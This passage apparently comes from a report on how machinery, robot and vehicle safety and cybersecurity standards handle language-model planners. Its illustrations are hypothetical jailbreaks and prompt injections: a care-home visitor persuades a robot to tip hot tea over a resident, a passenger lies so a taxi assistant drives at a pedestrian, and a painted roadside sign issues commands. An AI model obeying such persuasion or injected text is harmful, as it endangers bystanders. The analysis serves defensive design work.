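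Many known robot flaws are of this kind. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports on a new public database that lists 255 robot-specific flaws. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network, with no login and no action by the user. Such a database may undercount jailbreaks, because a persuasive prompt is harder to tie to a product and version number than a missing password is.

### A sentence from a permitted user

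The lounge visitor's attack does not depend on a missing password. Suppose the home has followed the standard and gives regular visitors a guest badge that lets them order drinks for the person they have come to see. Wearing the badge, the visitor presents a dangerous request as part of a game, and the planner accepts it.

The robot reads the badge and identifies the visitor, so authentication succeeds. Authorisation also succeeds, because guests may order drinks, and serving a drink includes picking up a cup, moving to a chair and opening the gripper. The integrity checks pass because the planner receives the words the visitor spoke and runs exactly the software the manufacturer shipped. Under a definition that Malm and colleagues quote, data integrity does not depend on what the data mean or whether their source is trustworthy. The gripper does not go to its predetermined state, because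 the robot detects nothing abnormal.

The draft standard requires a robot with a human user interface to be able to determine whether a particular person took a particular action, so the home's manager could find out afterwards who gave the order.

If the home had not given visitors a badge, the robot should have ignored this visitor, and the standard would have protected the resident. Withholding badges works only against outsiders, because a carer with a grudge or a resident who wants to hurt a neighbour already has permission to give the robot instructions. The home could exclude residents too, but a person with dementia who has to log on before asking for tea will often not get any.

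### Whether use control or input validation could cover speech

A defender of the standard could reply that its existing requirements already cover this and manufacturers only need to apply them to language. The best candidate is input validation. CENELEC's draft says this requirement aims to prevent misinterpretation, and gives "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions" as one example. It also lists semantics, or what the input means, among the things to check.

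This describes prompt injection well, as when the planner obeys a notice on the wall, but it doesn't fit a jailbreak well, because the visitor's sentence really is an instruction and the planner is right to read it as one. The draft's examples of validation are out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data, which suit a form with fixed fields. Speech has no such fields, and a sentence such as "Tip the cup out now" can be sensible at the kitchen sink and dangerous elsewhere. The requirement is also the same at all four levels, so a manufacturer aiming for level 4 would have no more input validation to do than one aiming for level 1.

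Input validation is more useful when the motion controller applies it to the planner's output. MITRE ATT&CK's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), which links its advice to this requirement, recommends that the program on a controller enforce intended operating ranges and fall back on a safe value or state if an input is invalid. The motion controller could refuse to open the gripper unless the cup is resting on a surface, regardless of the planner's command. That check would stop the visitor without anyone having to judge whether the visitor's wording is malicious.

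It is less clear whether the standard requires this, because the draft applies input validation only to a component's external interfaces. If the planner and the motion controller are separate components, the link between them is external to both, and the motion controller has to validate what arrives. If the manufacturer has the whole robot assessed as one component, the link is internal and the requirement does not apply. Suppliers of general-purpose software cannot decide this for the manufacturer. For example, CIP, a project that provides a Linux platform for industrial equipment, leaves input validation to whoever builds on the platform.

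The defender has a stronger argument under use control. At level 2, it is meant to reduce the risk that someone with simple means and generic skills will get round the limits on their privileges, which is close to what the visitor does. The draft also counts software processes as users and requires least privilege for them at that level, so they get no more permission than their task needs. A manufacturer could therefore treat the planner as a user that can request placing a cup on a table but not releasing one over a person.

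An evaluator might not notice if the manufacturer had failed to limit the planner's permissions. The requirement covers all users, but the draft's level 2 acceptance criterion mentions only human users, so a robot could pass even if only its carers' permissions were limited. Level 4 adds dual approval for critical functions, but if a second carer had to confirm every cup of tea the robot carried, the robot might not save the carers any work.

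The definition of a security level is also becoming less helpful to the defender. Malm and colleagues quote a definition that describes it as a measure of confidence that the system is free from vulnerabilities "and functions in the intended manner". A robot that drops tea on a resident is not functioning in the intended manner. The draft replaces this definition with "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". A manufacturer can satisfy the new wording by having the listed measures.

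So the standard allows controls that would stop the visitor, but its text does not direct designers to them. Use control enforces whatever privileges someone has written down. The visitor was allowed to order a drink but not to hurt anyone, and the robot can act on that difference only if the privileges include a rule about cups and people. To write that rule, someone first has to identify a hot drink above a seated person as a hazard, which is part of a safety assessment under ISO 12100.

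## Documents that connect machinery safety with cybersecurity

An assessment under ISO 12100 would identify hot tea as a hazard, and security measures under IEC 62443 would control who can give the robot orders. Several other documents try to connect safety with cybersecurity. Most focus on an intruder who gets into a machine's controls and weakens something that protects people, though some cover more beyond that case than others. They range from optional guidance to a draft European standard that supports legal requirements.

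### Attacks on the safety controls

ISO/TR 22100-4, a technical report from 2018, gives machine manufacturers guidance but sets no requirements. It places intentional abuse outside ISO 12100 and its risk assessment, but says it is reasonable for manufacturers to consider such threats anyway. Because the same committee prepared both documents, the exclusion is good evidence that the committee reads "reasonably foreseeable misuse" narrowly, even though the definition does not mention motive.

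The abuse in question is gaining access to a safety-related control system, on site or remotely, and manipulating it. An intruder might raise a machine's speed to a dangerous level, or lower a cooking temperature until it no longer kills germs. On the care-home robot, the intruder might raise the arm's speed limit or delete the fault record for the lid switch. Honest mistakes remain part of the ordinary risk assessment. A wrong speed setting makes the arm move just as fast whether a technician mistyped it or an intruder entered it, but ISO 12100 covers the mistake and the security guidance covers the intrusion.

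The report defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information. ISO took this definition from a US government glossary but deleted the second half, which covered attempts to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. The shortened definition still covers a break-in, but it may not cover a jailbreak by someone who is allowed to talk to the robot.

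IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, applies parts of IEC 62443 to safety-related control systems. The scope published by BSI focuses on intentional malicious actions that could stop such a system from keeping a machine safe. The attacker may reach the system directly or through other parts of the machine. If the care-home robot's planner could write to the safety controller's settings, the planner would count as an attack route.

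IEC TS 63074 excludes rewiring, swapped components and physical bypass, and the ISO report excludes the defeat of safeguards by physical manipulation. ISO 14119 already covers the case of a carer who tapes a fridge magnet over the lid switch, so these exclusions leave no gap there.

IEC TS 63074 also excludes threats that do not concern safety, a boundary that suits a bottling line better than a care-home robot. A note states that attacks can affect the other parts of a machine's controls, with possible effects on productivity, performance or quality, and refers readers to IEC 62443 for those. If an intruder slows the bottling line's conveyor, the owner loses money, and if the intruder speeds it up, a separate safety function should stop it before anyone gets hurt. The care-home robot's planner is also outside the safety-related control system, but it decides where the tea goes, so an attack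 on it could harm a sleeping resident by making the robot empty a cup over them.

### Malevolent or unauthorised action

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, has the broadest wording. Part 1 of the 2010 edition requires the analyst to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". Because of the "or", the clause includes malevolent actions that are authorised, such as the visitor's if the home has issued a guest badge. It also covers the hazards of the equipment as a whole, not only attacks on its safety functions.

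The next step is only a recommendation. If the analyst finds a malevolent or unauthorised action that is both a security threat and reasonably foreseeable, a security threat analysis "should" follow. The reader has to look for guidance on that analysis in security standards such as IEC 62443, but the visitor's order would pass their authentication and integrity checks.

Many robot manufacturers may never apply the clause, because machine builders usually work from machinery standards. ISO's first draft of the revised ISO 12100 listed the software part of IEC 61508 as a normative reference, meaning its content counted as part of the requirements. The third draft, which Certifico previews, lists that part only in the bibliography.

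IEC 61508 is under revision. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by a member of the IEC 61508 committee, mentions a new part from the semiconductor group and more detailed rules on data communication. The writer, who also sat on the ISO 10218 committee, says it is "always controversial" whether safety standards should deal with cybersecurity at all.

ISO 10218 now connects machinery safety with cybersecurity. Clause 5.1.16 of ISO 10218-1:2025 requires the manufacturer of an industrial robot to carry out a threat assessment, and to take measures if a threat could lead to a safety risk. Part 2 has a corresponding clause for the integrator. The standard therefore requires measures against an attack that could change the robot's speed, but not against one that only copies production data. Hartmann and colleagues count cybersecurity among the main reasons for the 2025 revision.

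The standard refers to IEC TS 63074 for the method, and IEC TS 63074 relies on IEC 62443. The committee member in ELE Times wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443 and reports that the working group is preparing further guidance as ISO 20218-3. The references could narrow the assessment in practice. An integrator who started by considering any threat to safety might well list a malicious order to a language-model planner, but IEC TS 63074 would then focus the assessment on the safety-related control system.

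The 2025 edition also introduces requirements for sending safety data over a network, mainly through a "black channel". In this approach, the devices at each end treat the network as unreliable and check every message for loss, delay and alteration. If the care-home robot used it, a garbled "path clear" message from a proximity sensor would make the robot stop. The checks would not apply to a command from the planner to open the gripper, because that command is not safety data.

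### Cybersecurity and AI in the revision of ISO 12100

The third draft of the revised ISO 12100, the basic safety standard for machinery, expands the scope to include the main safety implications of artificial intelligence and machine learning, and of vulnerability to cyber threats and data corruption.

A note in the first draft, which ISO put to a vote in December 2024, excluded from the risk assessment any misuse that is illegal or is not readily predictable human behaviour. Under the same note, designers should also consider cybersecurity attacks that could affect safety. Pouring scalding tea over someone is an assault almost everywhere, so the note would exclude the visitor's act as misuse and include it only if it counted as a cybersecurity attack.

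Whether an act is illegal is a poor test of whether a designer should foresee it. For example, an employer who lets staff tape over an interlock may well be breaking workplace safety law, but under ISO 14119 the designer should still plan for this kind of tampering.

The third draft of the revised EN ISO 12100 includes a note on security breaches, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software. Under the note, a breach does not create new hazards, but the designer should consider it as a possible trigger for harm from hazards already identified. The draft also lists a breach among the possible states of the machine, next to unintended self-developing behaviour by an AI system. But its annex of example hazards has no entry for an event caused by a cyberattack, and IBF Solutions expects this to disappoint readers who wanted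 specific guidance.

This treatment saves work on a conventional machine. A press has the same crushing point whether a worn valve or an intruder makes it close, so the security specialist can start from the safety engineer's list of hazards. That list is harder to complete for a robot that can pick things up. The care-home robot fetches cups from a kitchen that also contains a bread knife, and its manufacturer may not have listed the knife because no intended task involves it. Someone who gets the planner to fetch the knife has arguably introduced a hazard missing from the assessment.

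Even when a hazard is on the list, the estimate of its risk may not hold when someone intends harm. A designer thinking about accidents might expect a bumped tray to splash a resident's hand, but someone acting on purpose can choose a full cup and a sleeping resident, which makes the harm more severe and harder to avoid.

The measures in clause 6.3.5.17 of the third draft, on cybersecurity and protection against corruption, include controls on access to hardware, software and configuration data, control of remote access, isolation from networks, locked ports, multi-factor authentication, encryption, event logs and limits on session length. IBF Solutions describes these as rough measures, mainly for protecting safety functions from unauthorised changes.

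The session limit is one of the few that might affect the visitor. If a carer badges in, orders a tea and walks away, a short limit would stop the visitor from using the carer's permissions. It would make no difference to a visitor with permissions of their own.

The AI provisions address a different problem from jailbreaking. "Self-developing behaviour" suggests a system that changes as it learns and may later act differently from how it did when the designer assessed it. The care-home robot's planner can be jailbroken on its first day, even if its model doesn't change between software updates.

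IBF Solutions reports that the third draft drops the 2010 edition's instruction to identify where a machine's safety-related functions are not separate from its other functions. For language-model planners, this deletion may matter more than any of the additions above, because that check would expose a temperature limit that exists only in the planner's standing instructions.

The revision has struggled to get approved, for reasons mostly unrelated to cybersecurity. The first draft failed at the European level, and the second failed at both the international and European levels, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). France objected to the text on guards for moving transmission parts and to the concept of tolerable risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* explains that European trade unions also objected to that concept,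 because the EU's Machinery Regulation refers to residual risk instead. The third draft changes the text on guards but keeps the diagram of the risk-reduction process that France wanted amended.

Voting on the third draft closed on 15 September 2026, before the 12 weeks first announced had passed. A week later, Certifico's *ISO 12100:2010 in revisione* (2026) still listed the draft at the close-of-voting stage and described publication of the new edition before the end of the year as doubtful. Manufacturers have to keep using the 2010 edition until ISO publishes a new one. The security provisions will probably remain in some form, since they have been in every draft and were not among the main points in dispute.

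### How EN 50742 sets levels of protection

The third draft of ISO 12100 refers readers to EN 50742, *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption*, for detailed requirements. This planned European standard would help manufacturers meet parts of the EU's Machinery Regulation. CENELEC circulated a draft for comment in December 2025. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that, by 5 October 2026, the committee had dealt with the comments and sent a final draft to national standards bodies for the final vote. The published wording may differ from the December draft.

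The December draft applies to hardware that can transmit signals or data, and to software and data, if they could affect the safety of a machine. It covers accidents as well as malice, from development to decommissioning. It includes a machine's interfaces to outside systems but not the systems themselves, and it does not address the user's role.

The designer starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and then identifies the assets, which are the parts whose manipulation could directly affect safety. For the care-home robot, these would include the safety controller's program, the distance at which the robot stops for a person, the arm's speed limit and the signals from the proximity sensors. They would also include the service port and the wireless link, because an attacker could use them to gain access.

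The next step is a threat assessment, which uses the likelihood that an attempted attack would succeed. The draft calls this the attack potential, and it depends on the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and how exposed the machine is. The draft excludes the likelihood of being a target, on the ground that nobody can predict it, so a manufacturer may not argue that nobody would attack a care home. The draft is not fully consistent, because it describes a moderate attack potential as a reasonable likelihood of an attack *occurring*, which is close to the prediction it rules out.

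The designer deals with weaknesses in a fixed order that resembles risk reduction in ISO 12100. The designer first tries to eliminate the weakness, for example by disabling a port used only during development. If that is impossible, the designer mitigates it, for instance by requiring a login. The designer then describes any remaining weakness in the information for use, so that the owner can compensate for it. Security measures must not make the safety functions worse. If encryption delayed the protective stop by a tenth of a second, a robot travelling at one metre per second would go ten centimetres further before it began to brake.

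Each safety function receives its own safety-related security level (SRSL), from 0 to 3. The level depends on the attack potential and on how much the safety function reduces the risk. Suppose the manufacturer is choosing a level for the protective stop, which keeps the robot from driving into residents:

- If the stop runs on a completely isolated controller with no external interfaces, SRSL 0 applies and the draft adds no specific requirements.
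- If someone could change its settings only through a service port behind a locked panel, the attack potential is probably low, and SRSL 1 is enough.
- If staff tablets on the home's network could reach the settings, the attack potential might be moderate, which calls for SRSL 2. The draft would allow SRSL 1 if the possible harm were reversible, but a broken hip at the age of 90 often isn't.
- If the manufacturer could change the settings over the internet, SRSL 3 would be the likely choice. The draft gives a connection to an untrusted network as an example for this level.

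The main requirements then increase as follows:

| Subject | SRSL 1 | SRSL 2 | SRSL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, software and devices that can make changes | Authenticate them | Authenticate them | Authenticate each one uniquely |
| Permission to make changes | Authorisation | Authorisation | Specific privileges, for example by role |
| Integrity of software and safety settings | Check at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | Same checks, by cryptographic means |
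| Messages | Check integrity | Check integrity | Use secure protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Check against set boundaries | Also check syntax, meaning, format and data type | Also check against the context |
| Source of safety software | No requirement | Verify at installation | Verify at installation |

The row on input data improves on the draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2, where the corresponding requirement is the same at every level. A robot would need something like the check of meaning against context to judge an order such as "Tip the cup out now". But the requirements apply to the safety functions and their interfaces, so the manufacturer would have to check a new stopping distance value in this way, but not an order for tea.

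### The alternative route through IEC 62443

A manufacturer may follow IEC 62443 instead of using these levels. The draft calls its own method Approach A and the IEC 62443 route Approach B. Under Approach B, the development process must meet IEC 62443-4-1, and the machine and its components must meet selected requirements from IEC 62443-3-3 and IEC 62443-4-2 for their safety functions.

The required security levels are (2,2,2,0,1,1,2) in the seven-number notation of IEC 62443. Confidentiality has no requirement, presumably because reading a machine's data does not by itself injure anyone. Availability needs level 2 because it refers here to the safety functions, including the protective stop, which has to keep working during an attack.

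The two routes would probably produce different protection for a robot whose safety settings can be accessed remotely, although IBF Solutions describes them as equivalent. Approach A becomes stricter when a safety function is open to the internet, but the levels in Approach B stay the same. However, Approach B requires a documented secure development process, which a small robot company may find harder than any single technical measure.

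The draft's examples are closer to factories and building sites than to care homes. According to IBF Solutions, an annex works through a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and further examples are being prepared for later versions. The crane is more like the care-home robot because it also takes commands without physical contact. However, an attacker who imitates the crane's radio signal is impersonating the authorised controller, whereas the visitor in the lounge can give the robot commands without impersonating anyone.

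### Where the planner falls

The definitions in the CENELEC draft of EN 50742 make it hard to treat the visitor's order as corruption. The draft defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could lead to a hazardous situation. It defines a modification as a change caused by an intervention, and a note excludes normal operational changes to variables, such as opening a safety gate. The visitor's order, "Hold the cup over her and let go", changes the robot's current task, as every order does, but not its software or safety settings.

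A lasting change would be harder to classify. Suppose the planner keeps notes on residents' preferences, and the visitor persuades it to record that Mrs Okafor wants her tea at boiling point. This alters stored data and will affect how the robot behaves tomorrow, so it fits the definition of corruption much better, even though the visitor used the same microphone and the same kind of persuasion.

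The draft's logging rules follow the same boundary. The robot has to record changes to its safety software and safety settings, as well as user interface changes that can create hazards. It has to keep these records for at least five years and protect them from tampering. The log would probably contain nothing from the afternoon of the lounge incident unless the manufacturer had chosen to record orders too.

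A planner that runs on the manufacturer's servers is further outside the standard, because the servers are an external system and only the robot's connection to them is in scope. The robot can confirm that a plan came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way, but a harmful plan from a jailbroken planner would pass both checks.

The standard's general rule about connections might cover the visitor if read literally, though the drafters probably did not intend this. The draft forbids designs that allow hazardous situations through a connection, which it defines as any link that can exchange information, including an optical link or a single wire. A microphone that receives spoken orders might fit that definition, but all the drafters' examples involve equipment, such as a card reader, a building network or a service tool. The literal reading would also leave the manufacturer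 with little help in complying with the prohibition, because the detailed requirements apply to safety functions.

Security work on a conventional machine can concentrate on the safety functions because they are supposed to contain everything dangerous the machine can do. If the guard and the speed limit hold, an intruder's changes to the production program matter much less. The same reasoning works for the care-home robot only if its safety functions cover every serious harm the planner could cause. A protective stop covers a collision, but it probably wasn't designed to prevent a stationary arm from opening its gripper.

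A manufacturer could bring the planner inside the boundary by relying on it for safety, for example by using a language model's judgement as the only means of stopping near people. The planner would then carry out a safety function, so EN 50742 would apply to its inputs. At SRSL 3, the manufacturer would have to validate those inputs strictly and in context, including everything anyone said to the robot, and few manufacturers could show that they had done so.

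It is easier to have a separate controller enforce a rule that the gripper may open only when the cup is resting on a surface, and to treat that rule as a safety function. EN 50742 would then require the manufacturer to protect the rule and its settings, and the planner could not override it, whatever the visitor said. But none of these documents can require that protection until the manufacturer decides to create the safety function.

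## How road-vehicle standards separate faults, misuse and attacks

Three road-vehicle standards divide risks by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers unsafe behaviour without a fault, and ISO/SAE 21434, written jointly with the engineering association SAE International, covers attacks. Because unsafe behaviour without a fault has its own named category, car manufacturers get more help with it than robot manufacturers, who have to work out for themselves that a cup held over a sleeping resident calls for a safety function.

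### One pedestrian and three causes

A driverless taxi has stopped at a crossing while a pedestrian walks in front of it. The taxi has a language-model assistant that takes spoken requests from passengers and can send the driving software requests for a new route, a stop or a change of speed. The hazard is unintended acceleration towards the pedestrian.

One possible cause is a damaged memory chip that turns a request for no power into a request for full power. ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, covers this kind of fault. The manufacturer identifies the hazard, sets a safety goal (the car must not accelerate without a valid request) and adds measures against random hardware failures and design mistakes. For example, a second processor could check the first and cut the power if they disagree.

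The taxi may also accelerate when nothing has failed. For example, if the pedestrian is carrying a mattress, the taxi's perception model might mistake them both for part of a parked van. ISO 26262 offers little help in this case because it assumes that the intended functions are safe. Its first edition (ISO, 2011) left out "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when it has no fault. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that this omission leaves out.

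Finally, an intruder could get in through the taxi's mobile data connection and send a forged request for power to the motors. ISO/SAE 21434 covers this kind of attack. The pedestrian's injuries could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A second processor that relies on the same camera and model will make the same mistake about the mattress, and better training images won't stop a forged message.

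### How ISO 21448 deals with unsafe behaviour and misuse

ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", usually shortened to SOTIF. ISO (2022) explains the danger as a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit, and it may go unnoticed for years. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes it. The perception model's trouble with bulky loads is an insufficiency, and the mattress is the triggering condition. ISO's own example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

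The standard applies where safety depends on a system's understanding of its surroundings, from basic driver assistance to full automation. ISO notes that these problems particularly concern machine learning. Manufacturers evaluate known hazardous scenarios and then look for unknown ones, for instance through long-term road tests. The standard also covers communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it could apply to an assistant that runs on the manufacturer's servers.

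Reasonably foreseeable misuse is also in scope, and ISO distinguishes two kinds. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour by the car, as when a driver turns on a motorway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes such behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, but does not cause it. Examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt in a moving automated car.

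The distinction affects what the designer has to fix. If drivers use the motorway function near pedestrian crossings, the designer could have the car check its location before switching the function on. If drivers fall asleep, the designer has to keep them awake or have the car stop safely, and also deal with any perception problem that a sleeping driver would fail to correct. Under ISO 21448, harm involving indirect misuse typically requires two insufficiencies, one in the driving system and one in whatever should have detected the misuse.

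In ISO 21448, a note to the definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use of it "with the intention to cause harm". ISO 12100 has no such test of motive. A person who deliberately talks a car into hitting someone is therefore not misusing it under ISO 21448, even if the manufacturer could easily have foreseen the act.

### Feature abuse

ISO 21448 also lists exclusions in its scope. Besides the faults that ISO 26262 covers, it excludes "cybersecurity threats", without further explanation, and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse.

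Feature abuse is not among the standard's 34 defined terms, and the scope of the exclusion depends largely on the word "clearly". A driver who knowingly turns on an automated system outside the conditions in the manual is deliberately going against the intended use, yet ISO lists this kind of activation as an example of direct misuse. Ignoring the manual is evidently not enough to make an act feature abuse. The exclusion makes most sense for acts that nobody could mistake for an attempt to travel, but a manufacturer could interpret it more broadly to reduce its work.

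ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, defined feature abuse more narrowly, as "intentional alteration to the system operation". That describes tampering well, but it applies less naturally to a passenger who only talks to a car. The 2022 wording covers deliberate actions in general, so it is easier to apply to speech.

An act can meet the definition of misuse and still be excluded as feature abuse. Suppose a passenger who is late for a train tells the taxi's assistant to ignore the crossing. The passenger does not intend to hurt anyone and has not altered the car, so this can still be misuse under the definition. But it is deliberate and arguably a clear violation of the intended use, so the scope may exclude it. If the passenger wants the taxi to hit the pedestrian, the act does not meet the definition and is also outside the scope.

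### Who is responsible for deliberate abuse by a permitted user

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 matches causes of hazardous events to standards. It assigns reasonably foreseeable misuse to ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The table has no row for feature abuse, such as a permitted passenger deliberately abusing the assistant. If any of the three standards covers that case, it is probably ISO/SAE 21434.

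The definitions in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) are broad enough to make this plausible. An attack is a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, and an attacker is any person, group or organisation that carries one out. Insiders and people with permission can therefore be attackers. Risk depends on how easily someone could carry out the attack (attack feasibility) and on the attack's impact, which includes physical harm to road users.

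However, a threat scenario has to involve the compromise of a cybersecurity property, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. A security engineer who wanted to include the passenger could say that the taxi's driving commands have lost their integrity because they no longer serve the purpose the manufacturer built the system for. A colleague could reply that nobody altered anything, as with the visitor and the care-home robot.

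The standard's definition of a weakness supports the first engineer's view. A weakness is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, including a missing requirement, and an assistant that accepts whatever passengers tell it surely qualifies. But a weakness becomes a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it in an attack, and an attack needs a threat scenario, so the argument about integrity applies again.

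ISO/SAE 21434 still seems the better place for this kind of abuse, since its definitions don't exclude authorised users and ISO 21448 excludes the abuse itself. But the security team would have to accept the case. In a company with separate departments, the safety team could accurately cite ISO 21448 and refer the passenger's case to the security team as feature abuse, and the security team could accurately cite ISO/SAE 21434 and send it back because no cybersecurity property had been compromised.

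Neither revision now under way looks likely to settle this. Work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By July 2026 it had reached the working-draft stage, and the scope listed by ISO still excluded feature abuse in the same words. For ISO/SAE 21434, Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the joint working group, expected development to begin in 2026 and take at least three years. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status* lists "no change in scope or structure" among the group's decisions. The group plans to add at least two worked examples of threat analysis, one of which could show how to treat an authorised user.

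### UN Regulation 155

Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers need approval under UN Regulation 155 in countries that apply it. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, so it does not cover the care-home robot.

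UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, assess, treat and monitor cyber risks. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers vehicles from development until the last one leaves the road. The manufacturer then applies for type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before sale. For this, the manufacturer must document an exhaustive risk assessment, the measures taken and the test results. The authority checks these documents and tests a sample of the measures itself, mainly for risks the manufacturer rated high. After approval, the manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year.

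An annex lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider, including forged messages, tampered updates and malicious devices plugged into a diagnostic port. It does not mention language models, but a few entries come close:

- Staff may abuse their privileges. This is the nearest match to a permitted user who does harm, but the annex lists it only for the manufacturer's back-end servers.
- An innocent person, such as the owner or a maintenance engineer, may be tricked into enabling an attack. A jailbroken assistant is in a similar position, but the entry concerns people.
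- The vehicle may accept information from an untrusted source. The prescribed measure is to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages, which a real passenger's real words would pass.

The list is a minimum. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another suitable measure if the listed one is not sufficient. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. The definition does not mention malice or unauthorised access, which makes it the best legal basis for including the passenger. A manufacturer could object that the regulation is about "cyber threats" to electronic components and that a conversation is not one. Much would depend on the approval authority, which can refuse to approve a model whose risk assessment is not exhaustive, but would first have to notice the omission.

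### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026 the UNECE forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force as a UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect on the day it is adopted. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries under a different agreement, including the United States, where NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft in January. Each of those countries then has to turn the text into national rules through its own process.

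According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (an assurance case about safety) and monitoring of vehicles in service.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, reports that systems must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling manual controls during automated driving, and must include cybersecurity and software update capabilities. The regulation therefore keeps the familiar division between misuse and attack. Its general driving requirements may be more useful for deliberate abuse, because they also require the system to avoid collisions and obey traffic law. A taxi that accelerates at a pedestrian breaks both rules, regardless of what the passenger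 said or why.

Foreseeability still matters, since authorities will check whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer could argue that a passenger telling an elaborate lie is not reasonably foreseeable. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to help authorities apply the requirements consistently, but it was still a draft when UNECE prepared it for a September meeting.

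### A passenger who persuades the driving assistant

Suppose the passenger tells the taxi's assistant that the crossing is part of a film set, the figure ahead is a dummy, and the director wants the car to drive through it. The assistant accepts the story and asks the driving software to accelerate and ignore the figure, and the software complies.

ISO 26262 can exclude a planner jailbroken by a deliberate lie because no component has a fault. ISO 21448 could cover the case as an insufficiency in an AI-based algorithm, which its table expressly includes, but could exclude the lie as feature abuse. ISO/SAE 21434 could cover the lie as an attack, but could exclude it if the manufacturer decides that no cybersecurity property has been compromised. Regulation 155 could cover it as another relevant risk, but only if the manufacturer or the authority accepts that it is a cyber threat.

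The manufacturer would have more trouble disclaiming the same event if the passenger were honestly mistaken. Suppose the pedestrian raises a hand to thank the taxi for stopping, and the passenger says, "She's waving us through, go." The passenger means no harm, so ISO 21448 applies without any argument about abuse. An obvious remedy is to have the driving software check the crossing itself and let no passenger or assistant overrule it. This would also keep the film-set story from working.

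The answer changes somewhat in a car with a human driver. A separate UNECE regulation covers driver assistance systems that help to control the vehicle, and it leaves responsibility for control with the driver. If someone in the back seat talked the assistant into accelerating, the manufacturer could point to the driver's duty to brake. But pedestrians may have only a second or two, and ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to plan for drivers who are not paying attention.

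### Misleading text on a roadside sign

Now suppose nobody in the taxi speaks, but the taxi's language model reads a sign in the camera images and treats some of the text as instructions. The standard that applies depends heavily on who put up the sign.

| Sign by the crossing | Standard with the best claim | How it could be disclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| An official sign with unusual wording | ISO 21448, which gives uncommon road signs as an example of a gap in the specification | Hardly at all |
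| An advertisement that reads "Don't stop now!" | ISO 21448, with the advertisement as a triggering condition | The manufacturer could call it too unlikely to matter |
| A board that someone has painted to make taxis accelerate | ISO/SAE 21434, as an attack | The board is outside the vehicle and has altered nothing in it |

The painted board could be excluded from ISO 21448 as a cybersecurity threat. It fits ISO/SAE 21434 better than the passenger does, because whoever wrote the board's message has no permission to give the taxi orders. The taxi has also mistaken part of the scenery for a command, which is closer to an ordinary loss of integrity.

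Regulation 155 mentions manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The measure it prescribes is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which is little use against a painted board on public land. Verifying that a message is authentic doesn't work either, because the board carries no digital signature. Comparing data from different sources, which the annex suggests under tampering with vehicle data, would be better. The taxi could check a sign against its map and, more importantly, against what its sensors detect on the crossing.

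As with the passenger, the work for the innocent signs would partly protect against the malicious one. If the model never treats text in the street as an instruction, neither the advertisement nor the painted board can direct the taxi. But a manufacturer that follows only ISO 21448 may not go that far. The standard lets the manufacturer set its acceptable level of risk from traffic statistics, for example as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and confusing advertisements may be rare enough for the taxi to meet that target anyway. An attacker, however, can choose the most effective wording and put it beside the busiest crossing in town, where every taxi with the same model will read it.

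### How this compares with machinery and robots

Most robots have no equivalent of ISO 21448. ISO 12100 starts from hazards whatever their cause, so it does not exclude dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault, but it has no specific name or method for that behaviour. ISO is developing an equivalent for excavators and similar machines, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which is still a committee draft.

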